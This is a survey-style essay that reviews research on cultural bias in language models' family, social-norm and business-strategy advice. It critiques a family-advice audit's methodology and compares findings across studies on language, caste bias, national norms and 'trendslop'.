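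anchor = 1 + 4 × (x − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Several anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which the paper explains as national averages at the end of the answer scale. Under this formula, China's 1.00 for confidence in the government would mean that every Chinese respondent chose "a great deal", and Mexico's 5.00 that every Mexican respondent chose "none at all". More likely, the calculation stretched the differences between countries until some of them reached the ends of the scale. An anchor of 3 would then mean "in the middle of the countries compared", while a judge's 3 means "balanced advice", so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless even with the right questions.

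The Japan result depends heavily on these extremes. Jeripity Venkata reports that all three models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than surveys find them, and infers that the training text contains an outdated stereotype of Japan. But Japan's anchor is 5.00 for both marriage dilemmas, for therapy and for the religious event. No answer can score above 5, so these four of the ten dilemmas could not have produced a positive gap. The result held when Jeripity Venkata removed the marriage and gender dilemmas, but two of the 5.00 anchors remained in that check. The models may well have an old-fashioned picture of Japan, since adding "I am from Japan" lowered the scores, but the audit can't show that the picture is wrong.

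So the survey gaps, the country ranking and the Japan reversal are no longer supported. The raw scores do not depend on the survey, and neither do the differences between models, between dilemmas and between versions of the same prompt.

Better survey questions were available. Q38 in Wave 7 covers whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is almost exactly the eldest child's dilemma. Q27 covers whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, and Q17 covers whether obedience is an especially important quality for children to learn. Anyone could use the published answers to replace the anchors.

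Other studies have used different standards. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024) compared models' advice with Hofstede's dimensions. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models' answers to children, and gave the model judging them written rules for each country on subjects such as privacy, family and when to seek help. The researchers drew the rules from public sources such as the Cultural Atlas and UNICEF, and checked that none overrode child safety. Such rules suit advice better than a survey average does, but they can lead the judge to treat a reference work's generalisation about a country as the correct answer.

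### How far to trust the scores

Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 produced the raw scores, and no humans did any scoring. The correlation between the two models' scores was 0.575, so one model's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The judging prompt, as printed in the paper, contained the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma.

Telling the judges the user's country could have distorted the comparison, because a judge might score the same advice differently if told that the user is Nigerian. The design happens to allow a partial check, because the English prompt without a country was identical for Nigeria and the United States, but the judges were told different countries. The scores were 4.17 and 4.23, so naming the country to them made little difference there. No such check exists for India. All three Indian scores are close to 3, and the judges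 were always told that the user was Indian, so their low level could come partly from the judges rather than the advice.

Other evidence on model judges is mixed. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adapting texts to Indian culture, found that model judges scored the adaptations roughly 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than human raters did. The researchers suspect that the judges gave too much credit for superficial changes such as swapped names. Parham Pourdavood got better results on a simpler task, inferring which position on a survey question a piece of advice supports. In a check on 40 answers, a human coder and a model judge differed by an average of 0.175 scale points.

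Translation adds more uncertainty to comparisons between languages, but not to the English prompts that name different countries. Jeripity Venkata used Google Translate without having the translations checked, and acknowledges that a direct translation may lose the connotations a phrase such as "family obligation" has in Hindi.

A high score may also reflect sound advice. The person asking in these dilemmas usually wants one thing while the family wants another. The student hates the degree, the wife wants to keep her career, and the person with severe anxiety has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist. An adviser who takes the user's side will score as individualist, and in the therapy case will probably also be right. The dilemma about the harmful relative hardly fits the scale, because reporting the relative could put the wider community first. The average of about 3.8 over all 840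 answers therefore shows that these models usually support the person asking, but not that their advice is biased.

Jeripity Venkata's statistical test treats the 840 answers as independent, though they come from only ten dilemmas. This makes the results look more certain than they are, and the paper wrongly describes it as a conservative choice. A further analysis that allowed for similarity between answers still found a clear overall gap, but that gap depends on the same faulty anchors.

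Judgments by people from the countries concerned would be a better standard than any of these. *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* shows that such judgments can be collected. It gathered 1,718 crowdsourced rating sessions on five models' answers to the scenarios. No comparable study of family advice seems to exist.

### Whether naming a country changes the advice or only its tone

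By contrast, Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, found that naming the user's country changed the tone of Claude Sonnet 4's advice somewhat but had no detectable effect on the position it took. Pourdavood turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out and whose own parents want him to tell his son it is wrong. Claude answered each request first without a country, then with an opening sentence saying that the user was writing from one of twelve countries.

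Pourdavood's results conflict with the audit less than they appear to. In the audit, naming the country had a clear effect on Gemini and GPT-5.4, but the estimate for Claude was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The studies also used different measures. Pourdavood's judge identified the position an answer supported, while Jeripity Venkata's judges gave a general score for individualism. An answer that adds two paragraphs on respect for the parents before recommending that the user decline the marriage could get a lower individualism score even though its recommendation is the same. Some of the effect of naming the country in the audit may come from such changes in emphasis. The topics also matter, because Pourdavood deliberately chose questions on which countries disagree most, such as abortion and military rule, and a developer may train a model to keep the same position on some of those.

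Pourdavood also put the 55 questions to Claude directly, as a survey. Its answers were closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with the United States in 14th place. On more than half of the questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the national averages, which Pourdavood describes as a position that no human population holds. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a national average combines people who disagree and so rarely comes near the end of a scale, whereas Claude usually gave the same answer in all five runs. Many individual Germans would also fall outside the range of national averages. The result does show how little variety a single model offers compared with even one country.

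When the audit's prompts named the country, changing their language had only small effects. Claude's answers were more collectivist in the user's own language than in English by 0.14 points, while Gemini's were more individualist by 0.14 and GPT-5.4's by 0.09. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 ignores language, but its shift was not very different from Gemini's. Gemini's shift would also no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three models. These results don't support a general claim that one model uses a user's language as a cultural signal and another does not.

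Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested the effect of language with far more material. They took 600 questions from Interpersonal Skills Stack Exchange, an English-language advice forum, with 150 each on family, friends, relationships and work, and translated them into twelve languages. They translated much more carefully than the audit did, generating 32 candidates for each question and translating them back into English to find a faithful one. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the questions. Each model also had to choose among confrontation (raising the problem directly with the other person or an authority), disengagement (pausing, reducing or avoiding contact) and redirection (compromise, mediation or another indirect approach).

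| Recommended action | Question in English | Question in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 13.5% |

The models were a little less confrontational in other languages, as one would expect if language carries some cultural information, but the shift was only about five percentage points. The rate of disengagement, the category closest to cutting off a relative, hardly changed. These figures combine all four topics, so the effect on family questions alone could be larger or smaller. The dilemmas also came from people writing on an English-language forum, so a dilemma translated into Korean is not necessarily one that a Korean family would have. Won and Hu used no human raters and say that their results describe models, not speakers of the languages.

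Language may matter more for advice on mental health. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that, in English, models judged the same symptoms of depression to be more severe than they did in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Studies of people have found a similar pattern, but the difference is still a concern because someone who asks in Chinese may be just as ill.

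### A Chinese question for American and Chinese models

The audit included only American models. In July 2026, for *The Missing Sentence*, the blogger pakesmichael put one question in Chinese five times to each of five systems from American and Chinese developers. The user in the question is 28, works in Shenzhen and likes it there, but their ageing parents have found them a stable job in their hometown and keep urging them to return. The blogger set the scoring criteria in advance, and one was whether the answer said in some form that the decision belonged to the user.

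GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash (with and without extended reasoning) included such a statement in 18 of 20 answers. Of the two Chinese models, DeepSeek included it every time, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did and instead treated the parents as people the user had to reach an agreement with. All 25 answers made the same practical suggestions: agreeing on two or three years with concrete targets, visiting and calling more often, arranging health insurance for the parents, and perhaps moving them closer later.

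The test asked each system one question five times, and the blogger doesn't read Chinese. The scoring of the main measure is fairly trustworthy because the blogger and Claude scored it separately and agreed on all 25 answers. The test is too small to show much about Kimi K3, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that Chinese models give collectivist advice and American models give individualist advice.

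Four of DeepSeek's five answers redefined filial piety, the traditional duty to one's parents, as living one's own life well enough to support them. The blogger suspects that this idea is common on Chinese advice sites. If so, a model could learn from Chinese text to favour autonomy, a possibility the audit overlooks.

In this small test, every system recommended nearly the same actions, but their answers differed on who had the right to decide. The audit's judge model might therefore score one answer as individualist and another as collectivist even if a user who followed either would do the same things. The difference still matters to a family, because a daughter who tells her parents what she has decided may do more damage than one who negotiates her way to the same result.

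### Models compared with people who give advice

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared models with one of the likeliest sources of blunt individualist advice, the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice. Van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts to four inexpensive models and compared their answers with the highest-voted substantial comment on each post. One measure was a "leave ratio", based on how often the advice used language about leaving rather than staying. The average was 0.58 for the Reddit comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models.

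Models tell people to leave far less often than such forums do, so they are not simply repeating what the forums say. The gap was wider still in 153 threads where at least 70% of the comments leaned toward leaving. Many of these threads were about controlling behaviour, infidelity or threats to safety. The top comments in them scored 0.87, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and an open conversation about boundaries.

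The models used more therapeutic language than the forum, between 4.7 and 11 such terms per thousand tokens compared with 2.4, even for practical questions such as how to split the rent. So their advice can sound like self-help even though it tends not to recommend ending a relationship. ChatGPT did advise Barkin's friend to consider cutting off relatives. Van Nuenen's data can't show whether that answer was unusual or whether models treat parents and partners differently.

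Van Nuenen stresses that Reddit is not a neutral standard. Its voting system rewards certainty, and its advice assumes that people can afford to leave. The models were also among the cheapest available. When van Nuenen asked them to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. The models had evidently learned to give that sort of advice but gave it less often by default. This suggests that post-training contributed to the gap, though the study did not test models before and after post-training.

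A comparison with people on moral questions points the other way. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people's judgments change a great deal when a case involves someone close to them, for example when a person breaks the law for a parent rather than a stranger. Many models changed their judgments less or inconsistently. They may therefore give too little weight to family ties by human standards, although some of the stronger models showed loyalty where a relative had a clear duty of care. The two findings are compatible, because a model that treats a husband and a stranger somewhat alike could underrate what people owe their relatives and also overlook that a dangerous relative is harder to escape.

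### When local norms do harm

The audit treats a smaller survey gap as better. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a study of matchmaking in India, shows why narrowing that gap can't be the only aim. The study used profiles from the matrimonial site Shaadi.com and varied the candidates' caste and income. Models from five families (GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and the Indian-made BharatGPT) rated each match on social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility, from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste.

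All the models favoured matches within the same caste, rating them up to about 30% higher on average than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the castes grew, and the models penalised Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, further.

Part of this could be accurate prediction. In a 2012 survey, about 5% of Indian marriages were between castes, and couples in such marriages sometimes face violence, so a model that predicts lower social acceptance is right about the facts. But when a family uses the rating to decide whom their daughter should meet, the prediction helps keep the caste hierarchy in place. A developer could not determine whether that is acceptable by surveying local attitudes.

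The Indian-made model followed the same pattern as the others, so having a local developer doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. When given a caste and a point of view, the models reproduced the caste hierarchy in order, including the extra penalty for Dalits, so the problem isn't a lack of information about Indian norms.

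## Knowing other societies' norms and choosing between them

A model may give unsuitable family advice because it never learned what families in the user's society expect, or because it learned this but failed to apply it. Developers need to know which, because more text about the society could supply missing knowledge, while a failure to apply knowledge calls for different prompts or post-training.

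### Estimating everyday norms in 90 societies

One way to test a model's knowledge of a society's norms is to ask it what people there think and compare its answer with a survey. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations gave 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, bargaining in a restaurant or kissing in a public park.

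The researchers asked GPT-5 five times per scenario to estimate the average rating in each society. They then registered two predictions before repeating the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model can get differences between societies wrong in two separate ways. It can make them too small, which is compression, or it can attach them to the wrong societies. This invented example shows four societies' ratings of one scenario and the estimates of two imaginary models:

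| Society | Survey | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| D | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Model X ranks the societies correctly, and its estimates correlate perfectly with the survey (1.0), but their spread is only 40% of the survey's. Model Y uses the same four numbers as the survey, so its spread is right, but it assigns them to the wrong societies and its correlation is zero. Eriksson and colleagues measured spread as the standard deviation across societies. For each scenario they divided the model's standard deviation by the survey's, then averaged these ratios over all 150 scenarios, as they did the correlations.

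The real models did badly on both measures:

| Model | Share of the measured spread | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column instead measures how well the models can tell which of the 150 scenarios people in one society find more acceptable than others. The models were good at this, but a model can do well by learning only what nearly all societies share, for instance that some behaviour suits a party better than a funeral. Someone who tested these models on one country at a time would have concluded that they understood its norms.

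The models compressed only the differences between societies. When they rated different scenarios for the same society, their estimates were more spread out than the survey's, by a third to more than a half. Together with the high scores within societies, this helps to rule out the explanation that compression comes from models choosing numbers near the middle of a scale.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average about 70% of respondents were students. Chance variation in the samples also makes models look somewhat worse than they are. Correcting for this raises the share of the spread to between 47% and 54%, and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. The student samples probably don't explain the rest of the models' shortfall. The averages for students alone were almost identical to the full averages, and asking GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings raised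 its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

In an average society, Claude's estimates were closer to the local averages than 82% of respondents' own ratings were, and GPT-5.4's were closer than 46%. The results therefore don't mean that the models were worse guides than a random local. But the respondents were giving their own opinions, and might have done better if asked to guess the average.

### Kissing, talking and what gets written down

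Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Ranking the behaviours by accuracy gave much the same order for the other models.

The survey also asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to. Models did better where more people answered that the behaviour was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues noticed this with GPT-5 and registered it as one of two predictions for the other three models, and it held for all three.

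One suggested explanation is that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity than about other cultural differences, so models see more of them in training. This is plausible but untested, and 15 behaviours are limited evidence for it. If it is right, models' family advice is likely to suffer. Guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public, but few explain how long a nephew should wait before contradicting his aunt. Advice about a family quarrel depends mostly on norms about how relatives may disagree.

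A model's accuracy about a society's norms does not seem to depend simply on the quantity of text about that society. The models made smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of this advantage, and for some models all of it, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. The researchers also measured how much of each society's departure from the world average the models reproduced. All four models did best for Asia. Gemini reproduced about 44% of the size of these departures for Asian societies and 29% for Western ones. This is the opposite of the pattern expected from a model that is accurate about the West and inaccurate about the rest of the world.

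Most of the models were also poor at estimating how norms change. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from about twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with those measured using an older survey of 26 of the same societies. Three of the four models had essentially no success once the researchers excluded scenarios about listening to music on headphones, where the change is easy to guess. Gemini's estimates still correlated with the measured changes at 0.35. A model that can't distinguish old norms from current ones could easily give outdated advice.

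### Whether better questions bring out more knowledge

In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. It had a larger effect on the spread. Claude's spread doubled from 41% of the measured figure to 82%, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so most of the additional variation did not match real differences between societies.

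A further experiment suggests that some of that variation came from the language of the questions. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they used one language for all four countries, GPT-5.4's spread was on average no larger than in English. When they asked about each country in its own language, the spread doubled. Switching languages can therefore shift a model's ratings in a way that looks like cultural knowledge but isn't. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a cleaner test, because respondents in both countries had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

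Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to bring it out. Their results give some evidence for both. When they asked GPT-5.4 how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, instead of asking it to predict survey answers, its correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on the same 30 scenarios. Rewording a question can't add knowledge, so the original prompt must have left some of the model's knowledge unused. But no wording came close to closing the gap. The highest correlation from any of these prompts was 0.43, for Gemini in local languages, so some of the knowledge is probably missing, at least for ordinary behaviour.

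### What the models assume when nobody names a society

Most people who ask for advice don't say where they live, so the norms a model applies by default matter as much as its knowledge of other societies' norms. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked the models to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, and compared each model's ratings with its own estimates for each of the 90 societies.

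For three of the models, the closest match was the model's own estimate for the United States. For Claude it was Australia, with the United States second. In the models' estimates, the United States ranked between 40th and 81st of 90 societies in closeness to the average of the other societies' profiles, so these matches were not due to the United States having a typical profile.

However, the default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When the defaults were compared with the real survey averages, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th for closeness. The defaults apparently reflect a somewhat inaccurate picture of American norms. This may be partly because all four models, averaged over all societies, rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did. An American user could therefore also get advice that fits poorly, though the mismatch would be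 subtler than for an Indonesian user.

The distances are small because compression brings a model's estimates for different societies close together. GPT-5's default ratings differed by an average of 0.11 points from its American estimates and 0.19 from the mean of its estimates for all societies. The test covers manners, and a model might start from different assumptions when someone asks about a marriage.

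### Choosing among ten unlabelled answers

A benchmark released in October 2025 tests which answers models choose when the answers aren't labeled by culture. It consists of 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education, science, wellness, lifestyle and the arts. Each dilemma has ten possible answers, one for each of ten groups of societies, and the model must pick one and explain its choice.

The ten groups come from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership that surveyed managers in 62 societies and was published as a book in 2004. GLOBE scores societies on nine dimensions, including power distance, assertiveness, gender equality and orientation to the future, and clusters those with similar histories and scores. The clusters are Nordic Europe, Germanic Europe, Latin Europe, Eastern Europe, the English-speaking countries, Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, Southern Asia and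 Confucian Asia.

A model picking at random from the ten answers would choose each cluster's answer 10% of the time. On average, the 17 models chose the Nordic answer in 20.2% of cases, the Germanic one in 12.4%, the Middle Eastern one in 5.8% and the Eastern European one in 5.6%. The Nordic answer was the most common in all seven subject areas, and its share was highest for family dilemmas, at 23.9%.

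The models clearly preferred Nordic answers, picking them twice as often as chance would predict, but they still picked other answers four times out of five. The Germanic share was only slightly above chance. The developers varied the order of the ten answers and found that position had a negligible effect, so the order doesn't explain the Nordic lead.

Models from the same developer tended to make similar choices, while a developer's home country explained little. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, were in different groups, each with American models. This fits the earlier evidence that a developer's post-training shapes a model's values, though models from one developer usually share pretraining text as well.

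### What "individualist" leaves out

A preference for Nordic answers complicates the idea that models give individualist advice. These are some of the scores used in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, taken from the consultancy that publishes Hofstede's dimensions. A high score on "Achievement", formerly called masculinity, means that a society values competition and success over care and quality of life.

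| Country | Individualism | Achievement | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 89 | 16 | 18 |
| Sweden | 87 | 5 | 31 |
| Germany | 79 | 66 | 35 |
| United States | 60 | 62 | 40 |
| India | 24 | 56 | 77 |

Denmark and Sweden are more individualist than the United States on this scale, but far less competitive. GLOBE makes a similar distinction by splitting collectivism in two. Institutional collectivism is how much a society's institutions encourage people to share resources and act together. In-group collectivism is loyalty to one's family or organisation. Nordic societies score high on the first and low on the second.

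The eldest child in the family audit has a career opportunity abroad and parents who need support. A self-help columnist might say to take the job because the child's own life comes first. A Swede might also say to take it, but because public services should care for the parents and the siblings can agree on how to share the rest fairly. A judge who scores answers from collectivist to individualist could give both the same score, although only the Swede's answer includes care for the parents. The Swede's answer would also be of little use in a country without those services.

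The benchmark's developers say the advice the models favoured sought consensus, played down hierarchy, and emphasised planning and achievement. When models cited more than one GLOBE dimension in their explanations, the most common pair was future orientation and performance orientation, which appeared in about a fifth of those explanations. Gender equality and assertiveness each made up less than 3% of the dimensions mentioned. The models may therefore have chosen the Nordic answers more for their planning and negotiation than for their equality. However, models' explanations of their choices are weak evidence of what caused those choices.

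This advice is closer to the compromise and mediation that models favoured in Won and Hu's study than to "cut off your relatives". But it can still fail a user whose father expects to make the decision and would be insulted by a family meeting among equals.

### Whether the written answers produced the Nordic lead

A language model wrote the benchmark's answers, so the result could reflect that model's writing more than the 17 models' values. To make ten answers distinct, a writer has to exaggerate. An exaggerated Nordic answer suggests consulting everyone and finding a balanced arrangement, which is how chatbots tend to talk. An exaggerated Middle Eastern answer might tell the user to obey the head of the family, which developers train chatbots to treat with caution. The models could then have chosen the answer closest to their usual style, and shuffling the order of the answers doesn't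 prevent this.

People from each cluster could write the answers instead, and others from the same cluster could check that they recognised them. The Nordic lead would be much more convincing if it remained with these answers.

The developers also compared the models with chance rather than with people's choices on the same dilemmas. People in Cairo or Warsaw might pick the consensus-seeking answer more than 10% of the time too, especially if the answer meant to represent them was a caricature. The result therefore shows that the models have a preference, but not that it differs from the preferences of the people they advise. All the prompts were in English, and the models answered without extended reasoning, which many current systems use.

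### Giving advice in 36 national roles

*How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* comes closest to testing whether models hold knowledge that they don't apply. It tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, so its numbers are mostly of historical interest. The researchers wrote or generated 50 requests for advice for each of five Hofstede dimensions, each ending with a forced choice.

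In one request, the user could take a medicine that would help protect their family, who have weak immune systems, but it gives the user constant migraines and nausea. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. The researchers either told the model to imagine it was "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries, or asked in a language closely tied to that country.

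The correlation between the models' share of individualist answers and a country's individualism score ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 when the models were given a national role, and from −0.13 to 0.48 when only the local language was used. The answers reflected some differences between countries, but only loosely. They hardly varied on long-term orientation. More than 80% favoured long-term planning over tradition and the present, even for countries such as Georgia and Sri Lanka that score low on that dimension.

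The researchers conclude that the models could tell opposing values apart but did not hold to them when advising. The evidence that the models could tell them apart is weaker than it looks, because it rests on how accurately each model sorted countries into the two ends of a dimension. With national roles, accuracy was between 61% and 78% for individualism, and between 67% and 72% for uncertainty avoidance, which is discomfort with the unknown. But 25 of the 36 countries score above 50 on uncertainty avoidance, so putting every country at the high end would be right 69% of the time. For individualism, putting every country at the more common end would be right 56% of the time, and most of the models clearly did better than that. The sorting also appears to rely on the same advice answers, so it doesn't measure knowledge separately from its use.

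The country scores used to judge models' answers are also unreliable. Command R+ gave individualist advice 72% of the time when answering as an American and 20% of the time as a Japanese person, although the revised Hofstede scores, which the study used, rate Japan as slightly more individualist. The researchers treat this as a stereotype in the training data, but a model trained on decades of earlier writing would have learned the older scores. The choice of scores can greatly change a country's position. This study gives the United States 60 and South Africa 23, while Borah and colleagues list the older scores of 91 and 65. The same model could therefore appear accurate about South Africa under one set of scores and inaccurate under the other.

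Some answers were caricatures. Most of Llama 3's answers as a Russian included the word "comrade", and Command R+ advised a Russian to give up American social media and drink vodka with friends. When answering as an Armenian, Llama 3 supported its advice with an invented Armenian saying. Instructing a model to be "proudly and thoroughly" from somewhere encourages caricature, because the model is then playing a national character rather than helping a person who lives there. Later work on cultural prompting uses more restrained wording.

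The models may prefer long-term planning simply because planning ahead is often sensible advice wherever the user lives, rather than because of culture. The same applies to their preference for cooperation over competition. One request was about whether children fighting over toys should compete or negotiate, and few parents anywhere would recommend competing.

### When the prompt states the custom

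If a prompt states the local custom, ignorance of it cannot explain the model's answer. Borah and colleagues used prompts of this kind to test how models weigh custom against preference. They took 6,640 situations from two existing collections of cultural norms, had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that conflicted with each custom, and varied the nationality, age and gender of the two people involved, which produced 318,720 versions.

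Borah and colleagues describe Llama and GPT as leaning toward preference, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral as leaning toward the custom. These labels are relative, since even Llama and GPT usually followed the custom in the main comparison. A separate test, which varied how much the prompt revealed about people's age and gender, gave quite different figures for some models:

| Model | Preference allowed, main comparison | Preference allowed, age and gender test |
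|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36–37% | 36–38% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 33–34% | 74–78% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 16–24% | about 2% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 13–14% | 19–20% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 2–3% | 21–25% |
| Mistral (7B) | under 1% | under 1% |

Llama and GPT allowed the preference most often in both columns and Mistral least often, so those positions are fairly reliable. The order of the other models depends on the test.

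The benchmark also varied whether the person acting, the other person or both preferred to skip the custom. Borah and colleagues tested this with larger versions of the open models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the models' answers allowed skipping the custom in 2% of cases when only the person acting wanted to, and in 9% when only the other person did. When both did, the figure was 26%, so the answers usually favoured following a custom even if a guest and a host both wanted to ignore it.

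This seems to contradict the family audit, where models mostly took the side of the person asking, but differences between the prompts could explain it. Most of these customs concern small matters, such as tipping or when to start eating, and are easy to follow, whereas the family dilemmas involve a career or a marriage. The benchmark also states the custom as one of two options, which may lead models to give it more weight than if they had to recall it. Nobody has yet tested this second explanation by giving models the same family dilemma with and without a statement of the local custom.

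The country in the scenario affected the models' answers more than anyone's age or gender did. Models were more willing to let people put their own preferences ahead of custom in Western and Latin American settings than in the Middle East and in South and East Asia. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, and least about Bangladesh, South Sudan and Pakistan. Part of this must come from the scenarios, because the customs in them differ by country. In an American example, the choice is whether to tip 15–20% or round up the bill, while in an Afghan one it is whether a woman should cover her hair before going out. A model, or a person, could reasonably treat the second custom as harder to ignore.

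Borah and colleagues then put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each person what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Americans said they would follow their own preference 23% of the time, about as often as Indians (24%) and much less often than Brazilians (42%). Individualism scores would suggest the reverse for the United States and Brazil. This may be because people who value personal choice can still choose to be polite guests.

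GPT, Llama and Qwen chose the custom more often than these people did, and OLMo chose personal preference more often. None of the models reliably identified which scenarios people disagreed about. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24.

People agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. They may apply a simple rule to foreigners but see exceptions at home, where they know some hosts who would be offended and others who wouldn't care. So when a chatbot tells an Indian user what Indians expect at dinner, the user and the host may well disagree about that rule.

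## Business strategy and the pull of management fashion

Business advice is a good place to look for genre skew because management writing has its own fashions, which cross borders easily. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested this in a Harvard Business Review article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (2026). They conclude that models recommend whatever is popular in current business writing, almost regardless of which company is asking, and they call the result "trendslop".

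They put seven either-or choices to seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with 50 runs for each model.

| Choice | What the models usually recommended |
|---|---|
| Differentiation (a distinctive product or brand) or commoditization (a standard product at a low price) | Differentiation |
| Augmentation (technology that helps employees) or automation (technology that replaces them) | Augmentation |
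| Long-term or short-term results | Long term |
| Collaboration or competition with other companies | Collaboration |
| Decentralised or centralised decisions | Decentralised |
| Incremental or radical innovation | Incremental |
| Exploration (new lines of business) or exploitation (existing ones) | Depended on the model |

The last row is the exception. ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while other models leaned more toward exploiting what a company already does well, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study.

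### What moved the answers

Two larger experiments followed, each with more than 15,000 trials. In the first, Romasanta and colleagues varied the prompt, for instance by rewording the question, asking for pros and cons, or swapping the order of the two options. In the second, they varied the company, using a start-up, a conglomerate and a Chinese firm, among others.

For two of the seven choices, every change to the prompt moved the answers by less than 2%. For the other five, prompt changes moved them by about 22%, and most of that (19%) came from the order of the options. Describing a particular company moved the answers by about 11%. The order of two options is irrelevant to which one suits a business, so it is a bad sign that the order seems to have mattered at least as much as the description of the company.

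Order effects are common when models have little reason to prefer either option. *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, an audit of 42 models, found that order and wording influenced the models' picks even between two meaningless labels. A 19% shift can occur whether or not a model has a real preference. A model that recommends the long-term option 95% of the time when it comes first and 76% when it comes second clearly favours the long term. One that recommends it 59% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second has no real preference and tends to take the first option. So the models probably had firm preferences on the two choices that nothing moved, and weaker ones on at least some of the others.

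The thousands of trials show precisely how a model responds to these seven choices, but they cover only those seven, and each reduces strategy to a pair of abstract nouns.

A pilot replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, found that the company mattered much more. It covered four of the choices in 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mostly gave the fashionable answer to a generic question, but reversed its recommendation when the prompt described a specific organisation. The share of its answers counted as direct also rose, from 72% to 98%. Claude's answers were about as sensitive to context. If the runs were evenly divided, each combination of model, choice and prompt had only ten, so the percentages are rough.

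The two results may be compatible. The word "start-up" doesn't determine the best strategy, but a description of a company with falling prices and an idle factory may. If the pilot's descriptions pointed toward the unfashionable option, a competent adviser would have shown the same reversal. The pilot also used an older OpenAI model than GPT-5.

Deokjin Choi of Samsung Electronics also tested the effect of context in *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, using six scenarios from the history of the carmaker Tesla, each presented with and without the company's name. The models chose technology leadership too often overall, but naming the company changed their choices. The name didn't necessarily improve the advice, since the models may simply have reproduced what Tesla did.

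### Whether the popular answer is wrong

A model's preference for one option is a mistake only if the other would have served the company better. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers expected varied answers if models were responding to the details of each situation. But variety is a poor test of quality when the details don't show which option is better. If nothing in a description favours low prices over a distinctive brand, a model that always recommends the brand is predictable, but its answer can't be shown to be wrong.

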